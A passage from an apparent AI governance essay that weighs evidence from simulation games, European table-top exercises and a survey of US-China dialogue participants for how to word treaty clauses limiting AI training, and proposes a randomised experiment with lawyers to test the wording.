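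This fits the idea that a shared aim does not settle the details. But it was one session with students, and nobody repeated it using a draft with a fixed list of inspections to see whether that would have worked better.

A larger body of experience comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Players made few agreements to slow AI down and often broke them. Deals rushed through late in the game tended to fail, which is a reason to have a text ready early. But the findings are the facilitators' impressions of a game they designed, and the games did not compare different treaty wordings.

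Three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France are more informative about evidence and thresholds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 officials at a time played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. A rival model then appeared with similar abilities, few safeguards and openly available weights, so the governments lost most of their leverage.

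The officials could not reliably assess the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to share. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a crisis, because nobody had agreed on a trigger beforehand. They also found international negotiation too slow to help. These problems count against the broad ban, which has no trigger and depends on evidence that the developer holds. They also give some support to numbers and deadlines agreed in advance, although the officials were managing a national emergency and had no treaty to apply. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on rogue AI agents has the same limitation, since its players advised an American president on how to respond to a cyberattack.

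Kimmel asked people who had taken part in official US-China talks to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security holes in open-source software. Neither is a limit on training, so all three specimen clauses are far from anything they think the two governments could soon discuss productively.

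Researchers could test the wording fairly cheaply by adapting Canfil's satellite experiment to AI. Three clauses and six cases make 18 combinations. If they again recruited 450 lawyers and gave each one a random combination, 25 lawyers would read each combination, which is enough to show large differences. They should recruit far more Chinese lawyers than Canfil did.
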